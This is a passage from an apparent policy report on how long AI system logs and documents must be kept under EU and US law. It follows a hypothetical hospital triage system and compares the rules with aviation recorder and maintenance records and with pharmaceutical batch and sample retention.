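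With release codes and settings from many hospitals, researchers could start to separate the four possible faults before replaying anything.

| Where the extra kidney failure appears | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| At one hospital, among patients it saw after raising its threshold | The hospital's settings |
| At all the provider's hospitals, among patients seen after a change to the retrieval store | The new documents |
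| At all the provider's hospitals, among patients seen after an update to the fine-tuned weights | The fine-tuning data |
| Also at hospitals that use other companies' products built on the same base model | The base model |

These patterns can suggest a cause but can't prove it, because forty cases spread over several hospitals and dates leave very few in each group, and a provider may change several things in one release. A shared identifier doesn't help if one of the companies has deleted its part of the record, and a company's legal duty to keep logs may cover only the logs it controls. A hospital can reduce that risk by requiring the provider to send a full list of components with every release and storing the list with its patient records.

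## Legal retention duties, deadlines for claims and missing evidence

Under the EU's AI Act, the triage provider and the hospital would each have to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Some injured patients could sue the provider for up to 25 years after the system's launch. Lawmakers did not set these periods to match, and they come from separate laws on AI safety and compensation.

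### What the AI Act requires companies to keep

The Act's main record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients.

| Article | Who | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical and quality documents available to authorities | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
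| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs it controls | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs it controls | The same |
| 73(6) | Provider | After a serious incident, not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later study of the causes | Until it has told the authorities |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role in a decision to the person affected | None stated |

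Six months is the only retention period the Act gives for logs, and it has no formula for setting a longer one. A provider that deletes its logs after six months can cite that figure in its defence, though a patient's lawyer could argue that six months never suits the purpose of a system that ranks people with slow diseases. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

Article 12 also does not specify what most logs must contain. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the Act lists minimum entries: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For a triage system, it gives only the purposes the logs must serve, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system after its sale. A provider could plausibly serve those purposes by logging only a time,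 a version number and a ranking. Investigators would then lack the retrieved passages and the threshold. Mahale's specification is meant to fill that gap.

Besides technical documents, the ten-year rule in Article 18 covers papers on the provider's quality management, its declaration that the system complies with the law, and any decisions by the outside bodies that certify some products (text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*). The provider keeps these records for national authorities, so the article gives an injured patient no right to see them. If the provider goes bankrupt or closes, each EU country decides how to keep the records available.

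Article 73(6) restricts changes to the system itself, but only once someone has recognised a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to a person's health. If the hospital had linked a death to a low ranking in 2029, the provider would have had to tell the authorities before trying out a new retrieval store on the live system. In the triage case, nobody makes the link until 2040, and by then the provider may have changed the system hundreds of times.

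Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article sets no deadline, so a patient could ask for an explanation in 2040, but the hospital could explain only what its surviving records show.

### Why the logging duty starts late

These duties were set to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. On 8 July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which moved the date to 2 December 2027 for three sections of the Act, which include the articles on logging and technical documents. The regulation's preamble, which Mahale quotes, attributes the change to "the delayed availability of standards" and the late appointment of national authorities.

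The logging standard, prEN 18229-1, is still a draft from the European standards bodies. It also covers transparency and human oversight. A provider that follows a finished standard can be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, but only after the EU has published a reference to that standard in its Official Journal. Until that happens for this standard, each provider has to judge for itself what an adequate log contains.

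Mahale points out that the right to an explanation under Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the deferred logging duty that could supply the evidence for an explanation. A patient whom such a system ranked in March 2027 could ask why, although the AI Act did not yet require anyone to keep logs that could help explain the ranking. The hospital might also dispute that the right applied, because Article 86 concerns high-risk systems and the deferred sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

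The hypothetical triage system goes on the market in January 2028, a month after the new date. A provider that launched a system in the autumn of 2027 would generally not have these duties until it significantly changed the system's design.

### How long injured people have to claim

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's own machines or in the cloud, and an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. A company that supplies a defective component, such as a base model, can be liable alongside the provider, and an injured patient can then claim the full sum from either.

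The Directive covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. Its original wording set the start a day later but was corrected, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

A patient has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that can be held liable. A separate expiry period runs regardless of what she knew, and normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. If she could not sue within those ten years because a personal injury was slow to appear, the period is 25 years instead.

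| Date | What happens in the triage case |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | The system goes on the market, and both expiry periods start |
| 1 June 2029 | The system ranks a patient with early kidney disease as "standard" |
| 1 December 2029 | The provider and the hospital may delete the log of that visit |
| January 2038 | The provider may discard its documents, and ordinary claims expire |
| June 2040 | Researchers publish the pattern, and the patient learns of the defect and the provider |
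| June 2043 | Her three years end |
| January 2053 | Claims for latent injury expire |

A patient could therefore still have a valid claim about a visit for just over 23 years after the companies were free to delete its log. For the last 15 of those years, the technical documents could be gone too. The final deadline can also shorten the three-year period for suing. Someone who first fell ill and learned the cause in January 2052 would have only a year to sue.

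The 25-year period may protect fewer patients than it seems to. Suppose one patient's kidneys decline without symptoms and fail in 2041. Her injury was latent, so she can probably use the longer period. Another patient's kidneys failed in 2033. She knew she was ill but had no reason to suspect the software. The Directive's exception covers latent injuries, which its preamble describes as those with symptoms that are slow to emerge, and it may not cover an injury whose cause was hidden. On a literal reading, her claim expired in January 2038, two years before anyone could have told her that she had one. A court might read the exception more generously, since she, like the first patient, could not have sued earlier.

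If the provider substantially modifies a product, the expiry period restarts when the modified product is released. Ordinary updates do not restart it. If the faulty version of 2029 was a substantial modification, ordinary claims would expire in 2039 and latent-injury claims in 2054. Whether a change is substantial depends partly on what the provider foresaw in its original assessment of the system. In January 2038 the provider may discard the documents containing that assessment, so the parties could have to argue about the deadline without the evidence needed to settle it.

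### Losses and defendants outside the Directive

Under the Directive, people, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. The Directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

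Many of the harms that AI systems spread thinly over large groups therefore fall outside the Directive. The Dutch students whom DUO's risk profile singled out lost grants and suffered discrimination, but they could not have claimed for either under the Directive, even if it had covered a profile that old. A rejected job applicant would be in the same position. Such people can still rely on other laws, such as discrimination or data protection law, but these have their own deadlines and rules of evidence.

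The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with claims based on fault by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an October 2026 interview with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, covers the gaps the withdrawal left and renewed calls for legislation.

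A patient may also be unable to bring a product liability claim against the hospital, because a hospital that only uses a triage system is not its manufacturer. If the hospital raised the system's threshold too far, it would become a manufacturer only if the change was a substantial modification and the hospital then put the altered product into service. Otherwise the patient would have to sue it for negligence or under her country's medical liability law. The deadline for her claim therefore depends on which of the four faults harmed her, and she may need the records to identify the fault before she can work out the deadline.

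### Which countries have adopted the rules

A patient normally can't use an EU directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. The deadline for this directive is 9 December 2026, and many countries will miss it. Reed Smith found in late summer 2026 that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve more countries had drafts, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

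Germany has since adopted its law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the government published on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian software maker's guide to the new rules. Austria had closed a public consultation on its draft but had no government bill by 4 December. In *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026), the lawyers Michot and Kristensen expect a long delay in France, which took more than ten years to adopt the previous directive of 1985. They expect French courts to interpret existing law in light of the new rules in the meantime.

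A patient with a latent injury could lose the right to claim in a country that is late to adopt the new rules. The 1985 directive has the same ten-year expiry period but no extension for latent injury. If the triage system reached such a country in January 2028, while the old law still applied, and the courts could not interpret that law to allow more time, all claims there might expire in January 2038.

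Countries are also adopting different rules on evidence. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) compares the Danish and Finnish drafts. A Danish court could order a company to create new documents by compiling information it already holds, such as a list of every release that contained the suspect entry. A Finnish court could decide how the company presents existing evidence, but could not demand new material or enforce its order with fines or bailiffs. Finland and Sweden also use milder wording for the difficulties a claimant must face before a court presumes part of her case. Reed Smith doubts that the Directive allows countries to vary this test, and judges may have to decide.

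### Retention periods elsewhere

None of the US state or Chinese rules in the table below sets a retention period close to 25 years. The rules also cover different records, so a longer period does not always mean better evidence.

| Rule | Who keeps records | What they keep | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| California employment regulations, from October 2025 | Employers | Data that went into or came out of an automated decision system, and data used to customise it | Four years |
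| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | The full text of passages they black out in published safety documents | Five years |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | A public summary of the latest bias audit | Six months after the last use |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Network logs | At least six months |
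| China's Personal Information Protection Law | Organisations that use personal data for automated decisions | Impact assessments and records of the processing | At least three years |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers that sign it | Each version of the model's documentation | Ten years after release |
| The same code, for the riskiest models | Developers that sign it | Information about serious incidents | At least five years |

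California's employment rule is the most useful of these for attribution. It covers inputs, outputs and the data used to adapt a system to one employer, so an investigator could begin to tell whether a fault lay in the customisation or in a particular decision. If hospitals had the same duty towards patients, they would keep the details of a June 2029 visit until June 2033. That would help a patient who suspected the ranking early, but the evidence would be gone seven years before the researchers found the pattern.

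Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and postponed its start in 2025. As first passed, the law required deployers to keep their impact assessments for at least three years after the final use of a system. An impact assessment describes the risks a deployer expects, so investigators could not use it to reconstruct what happened to one person. New York State's RAISE Act, which covers the most powerful models, does not take effect until January 2027.

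The EU code is voluntary, although the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. The code would help the triage investigators learn which version of the base model the provider had bought and what its developer had disclosed about it. Like Article 18, the code preserves documents about a model but not its weights.

### American discovery and statutes of repose

American law relies more on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other, than on fixed retention periods. In federal courts, a party can ask for anything that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not legally privileged. It can request records that its opponent has or controls, including those that a cloud company stores for the opponent. It can also subpoena outsiders. A patient suing the triage provider could therefore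 demand the hospital's threshold history and the base-model developer's list of builds. The European Directive provides for disclosure only between the parties to the case and leaves evidence held by others to national law.

Discovery can produce only evidence that still exists. Once an American company reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if nobody has filed one, it must begin a litigation hold, which suspends routine deletion of relevant records. Before then, it may generally delete records that no other law requires it to keep.

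Many states also have a statute of repose, the American counterpart of the expiry period. In Tennessee, a product liability claim must generally be brought within ten years of the product's first purchase for use. Texas allows 15 years from the sale, with an exception for diseases whose symptoms appear after that. California has no general statute of repose for products. If the triage provider had sold its system in all three states in January 2028, the findings of 2040 would come too late for patients in Tennessee. Patients in Texas and California could still have claims, subject to the ordinary time limits that run from an injury or its discovery. This assumes that the court treats the software as a product, which is unsettled in American law.

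### When the log is gone

The patient in the earlier example, whom the system ranked "standard" on 1 June 2029, sues the provider in an EU country in 2041. The provider replies that it deleted the log in December 2029, as the AI Act allowed.

Under Article 9 of the Directive, she can ask the court to order disclosure once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may read a document. If the provider fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective, unless the provider proves otherwise.

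This presumption probably does not help her, because the wording suggests that lawful deletion before anyone expected a claim does not trigger it. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a log that the provider deleted twelve years ago is not at its disposal. The preamble describes the presumption as an incentive to obey the duty to disclose, which also suggests that it is aimed at companies that withhold evidence. But a company that deletes its logs as early as it can defeats the purpose of the article as much as one that withholds them. Michot and Kristensen note that the Directive never defines a failure to disclose, so national laws and courts will have to.

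A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The preamble's example is a product without the logging function that the law requires. The presumption therefore applies against a provider that never built the function. It probably doesn't apply against one that built it and later deleted the logs, even after only three months, because the product itself met the rule.

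Her best route may be the provision that applies when technical or scientific complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, even after the remaining evidence is disclosed. She then need only show that a defect, or its link to her illness, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and does not require her to explain how the AI system works. The registry could supply much of the evidence she needs. But in the earlier example, accurate exposure records produced a figure of 60 percent and badly mixed ones only 29 percent, which a court might not accept as showing a likely link. A hospital that deletes its full logs but keeps a short exposure record could still preserve most of what a patient needs for this provision.

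An earlier judgment could also help. Under the preamble, a court should be able to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The passage seems written for physical goods, but every copy of release 4.2 contains the same software. If one patient with a full log proved the release defective, others might rely on her case, though they would still need a record showing that release 4.2 had ranked them.

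The provider can rebut each of these presumptions. A presumed defect also doesn't establish causation. The court presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of the defect, and late treatment of a disease that worsens slowly may or may not qualify. If it doesn't, the claimant has to prove the link or rely on the provision for excessive difficulty, under which she only has to show that the link is likely.

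### Sanctions in American courts

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. It applies if a party should have preserved information for a lawsuit but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced from another source. The judge can then respond at two levels.

If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the patient's lawyers present evidence about the missing log. The judge can impose severe sanctions only after finding that the party that lost the log intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the log was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

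| What happened in 2029 | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| Routine deletion in December, with no sign of a dispute | No sanction, because no duty to preserve had begun |
| A nurse complained in October about a low ranking, but knew of no injury | Probably the same, though the patient could argue that the complaint was a warning |
| A patient's lawyer wrote in October, and staff forgot to stop automatic deletion | Measures to cure the harm to her case |
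| A manager read the lawyer's letter and ordered the deletion | The severe sanctions become available |

Even gross carelessness is not enough for the last row of the table. Breaking a separate record-keeping law is not enough on its own either. The committee that drafted the rule noted that a party may have a duty under such a law without having had to preserve the records for the lawsuit in question.

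Neither legal system, then, has a strong remedy when a log is deleted before anyone expects a claim. Sanctions under Rule 37(e) require that expectation, and when harm is latent, nobody has it until most of the logs are gone. American courts have sometimes relaxed the rules of proof in other ways, such as dividing liability among drug makers by market share, but the question in those cases was who made a product, not how it failed.

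### The incentive to delete

A company that knows this can work out whether its records are worth keeping. Suppose that keeping the full set for one system costs 50,000 euros and that the chance of a claim is 2 percent. If a claim comes, the company expects to pay 10 million euros with the records and 4 million without them, because some patients would fail to prove their case and others would settle for less. Its expected costs are

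keep: 50,000 + 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 250,000 euros

delete: 0.02 × 4,000,000 = 80,000 euros

Deleting the records saves 170,000 euros. Storage accounts for 50,000 of this, and the other 120,000 is compensation that injured people would, on average, no longer receive.

Now suppose courts presume a defect whenever the records are missing, and this raises the expected payout without records to 13 million euros. Deleting the records then costs 0.02 × 13,000,000 = 260,000 euros, and keeping them is 10,000 euros cheaper.

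The margin is thin, and it is worth seeing what it depends on. Keeping is cheaper only if

payout without records − payout with records > cost of keeping ÷ chance of a claim

which here is 50,000 ÷ 0.02, or 2.5 million euros. If the chance of a claim is only 0.5 percent, the difference has to exceed 10 million, so the payout without records would have to be above 20 million. Delay has a similar effect. A company that expects to pay eleven years from now, and discounts future costs by 3 percent a year, needs a difference of about 3.5 million euros, and the presumption in the example no longer suffices. Latent harms tend to be both uncertain and distant, so the presumption is weakest where the records matter most.

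The presumption also might not apply to lawful deletion. If courts decide that it doesn't, the payout without records stays close to 4 million euros, and a company that considers only its own costs will delete its records.

A retention duty backed by fines avoids this problem because it applies whether or not anyone sues. The AI Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover when providers and deployers breach their duties. A hospital that deletes its logs after three months, before the required period ends, risks such a fine. After that period, the fine no longer deters deletion, and the calculation above applies. A longer retention period would therefore help these patients more than a heavier fine.

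### How records protect the defendant

A company can also use records to show that it was not to blame, so they often would not raise the payout, although the example assumes they always do. Under the Directive, the company bears the burden of proving most defences.

| Defence in Article 11 | Who might use it in the triage case | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| The defect probably arose after the product went on the market | The provider, if an outsider altered the hospital's copy | A hash of the original release and a history of later changes |
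| Scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect | The provider | Dated test results and contemporary research |
| The defect in the product came from its design or from the product maker's instructions | The developer of the base model | The base model's weights and the provider's specifications |
| The defect lies in a part that the modifier did not change | A hospital that substantially modified the system | A record of exactly what it changed |

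A provider cannot use the first defence if the defect came from software, updates or a related service under its control, or from its failure to supply a safety update. The legal blog Product Law Perspective says this exception limits the second defence, but the legal text applies it to the first.

The second, known as the development risk defence, depends on old evidence. The provider is judged against the most advanced knowledge anyone could have obtained, not what it happened to know. The test covers the whole period in which the provider controlled the product. If the provider could still send updates at the end of 2030, it would have to show that nobody could have discovered the fault by then. This would be hard for a provider sued in 2041 if it had discarded its test reports in January 2038. Some countries reject the defence for some or all products. Covington reports that Finland's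 draft leaves it out entirely, while Germany's and several others keep it.

A provider can also use records to defeat a claim without any of these defences. Suppose the log shows that the model gave the patient a score of 0.64, and that the hospital had set the threshold to 0.70 although the provider recommended 0.60. If 0.64 was a sound score, the product was probably not defective, and the hospital was at fault. Without the log, the provider might have no evidence to rebut a plausible claim based on the registry. If the score was also too low, the provider would remain liable to the patient for the full damage, because the Directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when someone else contributed to the harm. The provider could try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law, but it would need the same log to do so.

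Michot and Kristensen therefore advise companies to keep thorough records of design, testing, monitoring and corrections so that they can rebut the presumptions. Product Law Perspective suggests taking the 25-year period into account in document retention policies. This advice is sensible for a company that expects its records to support its defence, but in 2029 the provider does not know what its logs will show in 2041. A provider that suspects a fault in its system has reason to let its logs expire, and patients are most likely to need that provider's records.

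## Aviation: overwritten recordings and records that follow the aircraft

A cockpit voice recorder keeps only the latest few hours of sound and records over anything older. Records of an aircraft's condition stay with it while it is in service and pass to each new owner. Similarly, a hospital could let its full AI logs expire unless something goes wrong, but permanently keep a short history of versions and settings.

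### The recording loop

The recorder picks up the pilots' conversation, radio calls, alarms and engine noise whenever the aircraft has power. It records in a loop, so the sound of an event is lost unless the recorder stops before recording over it. A serious crash usually stops it by cutting the power, but after a lesser event someone has to switch it off.

On 2 February 2026 the FAA (2026), the US aviation regulator, raised the minimum recording time for newly built aircraft from two hours to 25. The rule applies to airliners built since May 2025, as Congress had already required, and extends to the lightest aircraft in February 2029. Europe has required 25 hours on large new aircraft since 2021.

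The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, had asked for the change in 2018. Its report listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recorders had overwritten the relevant sound, and by January 2024 the NTSB had investigated at least 14 more.

The request followed a near-collision at San Francisco in July 2017. An Air Canada Airbus was cleared to land on a runway but lined up with a parallel taxiway. It descended to 100 feet and flew over one aircraft on the taxiway, then a second, before it started to climb. By the time Air Canada's managers understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach. Investigators therefore had no direct evidence of what the pilots noticed or how they made their decisions.

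Even a 25-hour recorder might not have preserved that recording, because notification took 46 hours. That would have depended on how long the aircraft had power in the meantime and whether the airline stopped the recorder sooner. In another case on the FAA's list, a loss of pitch control during take-off from Austin in 2013, notification took four days.

Recording for longer adds little cost. The FAA expects a 25-hour recorder to cost at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, and puts the total cost over 20 years at no more than $69.7 million, discounted at 7 percent a year. It could not estimate how many accidents the extra audio would prevent, but the US government values preventing one death at $13.7 million, so preventing about five deaths would cover the cost.

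Replacing the recorders on 23,273 existing aircraft would cost far more, about 582 million dollars before discounting, at 25,000 dollars each. The manufacturer L3Harris called that price too high. The FAA left existing aircraft out of its rule, though Congress has separately given airlines until May 2030 to replace their recorders. By the FAA's figures, installing the longer memory at the factory costs about a fifth as much per aircraft as adding it later.

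### The pilots' objections

Thirty-seven commenters on the draft rule raised the privacy of flight crews. Several pilots' unions feared that recordings would reach people who had no right to them. The Teamsters union and some individuals expected pilots to speak less freely if an employer might later misread a remark, which they warned could lead to mishaps. The Independent Pilots Association worried about punishment and said that other countries already use recordings to treat accidents as crimes. A few individuals pointed out that a 25-hour recording would include earlier flights unrelated to the event.

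The FAA replied that its regulations forbid it from using a recording to impose a civil penalty or act against a pilot's certificate. It said nobody had reported it misusing a recording or passing one to unauthorised people, and concluded that the need for evidence outweighed the privacy risk from recordings under its control. But after an investigation it returns the recorder to the aircraft's owner or operator, and it has no power over what an airline does with the contents. It advised pilots to raise that with the airlines, which does little to address their fear of their employers.

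Nurses could object in the same way to a log of every ranking they override. A nurse who expected to be disciplined might stop overriding rankings, or stop writing down why, and investigators would lose evidence of whether nurses followed a low ranking. A hospital could promise not to use the log for discipline, but it could not bar every use of the log to assign blame, because injured patients need it to show who was responsible.

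### Records that pass to the next owner

Two regulations in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, set out which maintenance records to keep. Section 91.417, in *Maintenance records*, covers owners and operators in general. Section 121.380, in *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, covers airlines.

| Record | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Routine maintenance, repairs and inspections | One year, or until someone repeats or supersedes the work |
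| An airline's last complete overhaul of an airframe, engine, propeller or appliance | Until an overhaul of equal scope supersedes it |
| List of defects from an inspection (section 91.417 only) | Until someone repairs them and approves the aircraft for service |
| Hours in service, status of life-limited parts, time since required overhauls, inspection status, compliance with FAA safety orders, major alterations | Until the owner sells the aircraft, when the records go to the buyer |

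An airline that sells an aircraft must also give the buyer the maintenance records it is still required to keep, though the buyer may let the airline hold them. The buyer must still produce them if the FAA or the NTSB asks.

eCFR's *Disposition of life-limited aircraft parts* defines a life-limited part as one with a mandatory replacement limit. The limit can be in hours, calendar time or cycles of operation, such as a take-off and landing. Suppose a turbine disc has a limit of 20,000 cycles. Its first owner uses 12,000 and its second uses 5,000, so the third can safely use 3,000. If the first owner's record is missing, the third will count only 5,000 cycles and believe that 15,000 remain.

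FAA's *Maintenance Records* (1998), guidance for owners other than airlines, allows an owner who has lost an aircraft's records to estimate the airframe's hours from the papers of mechanics and repair shops, and make a notarised statement. For life-limited parts, however, it accepts only the actual record since the part was new. In a separate legal interpretation, the FAA requires records that establish a part's status "with a high degree of certainty". Congress also ordered the agency to keep expired parts from returning to service. FAA's *Safe Disposition of Life Limited Aircraft Parts* (2002) lists methods for doing this, including storing a removed part separately, marking it permanently and destroying it.

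Aircraft owners have an immediate reason to keep these records. Inadequate records can invalidate the certificate an aircraft needs to fly, and the FAA advises buyers to examine the records before they buy. AI providers can save money by deleting logs, but they would have a similar reason to keep them if hospitals could use only triage releases with complete records. A provider with gaps in its records would lose sales in 2029, whether or not anyone sued it in 2041.

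### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon, a door plug came off a three-month-old Boeing 737-9. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some versions of the aircraft have an exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concluded that the four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

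In September 2023, Boeing staff at the factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug so that a supplier's workers could replace five faulty rivets beside it. Boeing's procedures called for a removal record, a factory document listing the steps for putting the bolts back and the inspections to confirm this was done, but nobody created one. The evening after the plug was opened, someone closed it without the bolts, when nobody from the only team allowed to do this work was on duty. Because there was no removal record, no inspector knew to check the plug.

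Boeing had documented 62 other openings or removals of such plugs since 2018, so the procedure could work. But the instructions ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record, and Boeing had known of compliance problems for at least ten years. A provider can avoid some of these problems by having its software automatically record every change of version or threshold.

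The voice recording was lost too, although everyone on board knew that something had gone wrong. Under Alaska Airlines' manual, pilots were supposed to pull the recorder's circuit breaker as soon as possible after securing the aircraft, but they didn't. By the time maintenance staff reached it, the recorder had overwritten everything up to about an hour and 20 minutes after the plug came off. Investigators therefore couldn't tell whether anything besides the noise had kept the captain and a flight attendant from hearing each other. The flight data recorder, which must hold at least 25 hours of measurements such as the aircraft's movements, still had data from the whole flight.

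Alaska Airlines has since told its dispatchers and maintenance controllers to check that someone has pulled the breaker. The NTSB counted 22 investigations since October 2018, including this one, that were hampered by overwritten recordings. A litigation hold can fail in the same way if a hospital has not decided who will switch off automatic deletion.

### How investigators found the cause

The plug turned up two days later in a Portland neighbourhood, according to NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). If the bolts had been in place, they would have damaged the edges of their holes as the plug moved upwards, but investigators found no such damage. Faint rings left by washers showed that someone had once fitted bolts. Lines of dirt and petroleum jelly showed that the plug had moved gradually upwards over earlier flights.

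The aircraft had a matching, undamaged plug on its right side. When investigators removed its bolts, it stayed in place, and pushing it up took more than 150 pounds of force. Boeing engineers then used data from the last nine flights to model the loads on the left plug. The results suggested that vibration and flexing in ordinary flight had moved it a little at a time. Investigators could change one thing on an intact copy and observe the effect, much as they can when replaying an AI system.

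To learn how the bolts had gone missing, the NTSB assembled a timeline from factory messages, emails, timecards, badge logs and interviews. At about 18:39 on 19 September 2023, one Boeing employee had texted another a photograph during a discussion of refitting the cabin interior. The photograph shows the plug closed, with bolts missing from all three visible positions. Boeing keeps 737 production records for the life of the product plus ten years, so investigators could consult those too. Boeing keeps security video for only 30 days, and the accident happened 108 days after the photograph.

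The NTSB never established who opened or closed the plug. It could still attribute the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, with ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing factor, because the work was done in Boeing's factory. In the triage case, a missing record might hide which organisation was responsible. After eleven years, few text messages or clear memories would remain to replace it, and a deleted model leaves no physical traces like those around the bolt holes.

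### Applying the two methods to AI

The FAA's rule makes the recording loop 12.5 times as long. Lengthening the AI Act's six-month minimum by the same factor would preserve the log of a visit on 1 June 2029 only until about September 2035, nearly five years before researchers find the pattern.

A loop can still work for AI failures that someone notices quickly. Software could automatically save the full log whenever a nurse overrides a ranking or a patient dies in the emergency department. But a patient with early kidney disease who waits too long and then goes home would not trigger a save. For such patients, the hospital has to decide what to keep before it has any sign of harm.

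Aircraft status records are a better model for latent harm, but they mostly describe an aircraft's current condition. This is enough to track wear, because the total cycles on a turbine disc include all its past use. A hospital, though, can't work out from its current threshold of 0.60 that it used 0.70 in 2029. An AI version history therefore has to keep every superseded entry, with the dates when it applied.

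The aviation rules also depend on there being a next owner. Neither regulation sets a period for keeping status records after an aircraft's final retirement, and a triage system that nobody uses any more has no buyer to take over its records. Boeing's retention period for production records would work better here, because the ten years begin only when the product's life ends. If hospitals stopped using the triage system at the end of 2030, the provider would have to keep its records until the end of 2040, about six months after the researchers publish their findings. Under the AI Act, the provider can discard its technical documents almost three years earlier, in January 2038.

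## Pharmaceuticals: batch records, retained samples and long archives

Drug makers have to keep samples of what they sell as well as the paperwork. If scientists later suspect a hazard that nobody tested for, a laboratory can test an old sample for it. The nearest equivalent in AI is keeping the model's weights, which the AI Act does not require.

### What the rules require

US manufacturing rules in the eCFR require a record for every batch of a drug, including the dates, the equipment, the ingredient lots and the people who carried out and checked each significant step. An investigator can use inventory records to find every batch that contains a particular ingredient lot, then use distribution records to find the customers who received each batch.

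The maker must also keep a reserve sample of each batch, at least twice the amount needed for the required tests. It must store the sample in the same kind of container as the marketed product, or one with essentially the same characteristics. It must also generally inspect samples from representative batches for deterioration once a year.

| Record | Minimum period | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
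| US batch records (21 CFR 211.180) | 1 year | The batch's expiry date |
| US reserve samples (21 CFR 211.170) | 1 year | The drug's expiry date; for an active ingredient, the expiry date of the last lot made with it |
| US adverse-event records (21 CFR 314.80) | 10 years | Not stated |
| EU clinical trial master files (Regulation 536/2014, Article 58) | 25 years | The end of the trial |
| EU drug-safety records on a product (Regulation 520/2012, Article 12) | As long as the product is authorised, plus 10 years | The end of the authorisation, for the 10 years |
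| EU blood traceability, current directive | 30 years | Not stated; UK regulations count from receipt of the blood |
| EU blood traceability, new regulation | 30 years | Distribution or, where applicable, disposal or export |

For over-the-counter drugs with no expiry date, the US retention periods for manufacturing are three years from distribution. The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* contains the ten-year rule for adverse events. *Minimum requirements for the quality systems for the performance of pharmacovigilance activities* contains the EU drug-safety periods. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) amended other parts of that regulation but did not change these periods.

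American retention periods for manufacturing records and samples are short. If a company makes a tablet in June 2012 with a two-year shelf life, it may discard the records and the sample in June 2015. That is long enough to trace harm from a wrong dose or a fast-acting contaminant, but not a cancer that takes years to appear.

The blood rules account for slower harm, since an infection such as hepatitis C can take decades to destroy a liver. They also do more than the drug rules to connect products with people. The European Union (2024) regulation that replaces the blood directive from August 2027 requires records to link each donor to each recipient, using a code that does not reveal the donor's identity. If a blood establishment closes, it must transfer the data to another organisation for the rest of the 30 years. The American rules on workplace exposure and aircraft records have no such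 safeguard for a firm that closes without a successor.

An exposure record for the triage system could work the same way. If kept for thirty years, the record of a visit on 1 June 2029 would last until June 2059, more than six years after the last claims for latent injury expire in January 2053. None of the other periods in the table would reliably reach that date.

A trial master file holds the documents that allow someone to verify how a clinical trial was run. The European Union requires the trial's sponsor to put named people in charge of the archive, keep the contents legible for 25 years and make any alteration traceable. These duties pass to anyone who takes over the file. *Archiving and retention of clinical trial records*, official British guidance, also gives a general minimum of 25 years, under rules that took effect on 28 April 2026. For trials they applied for before that date,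 sponsors need only keep the files for five years.

### Valsartan: a contaminant nobody was looking for

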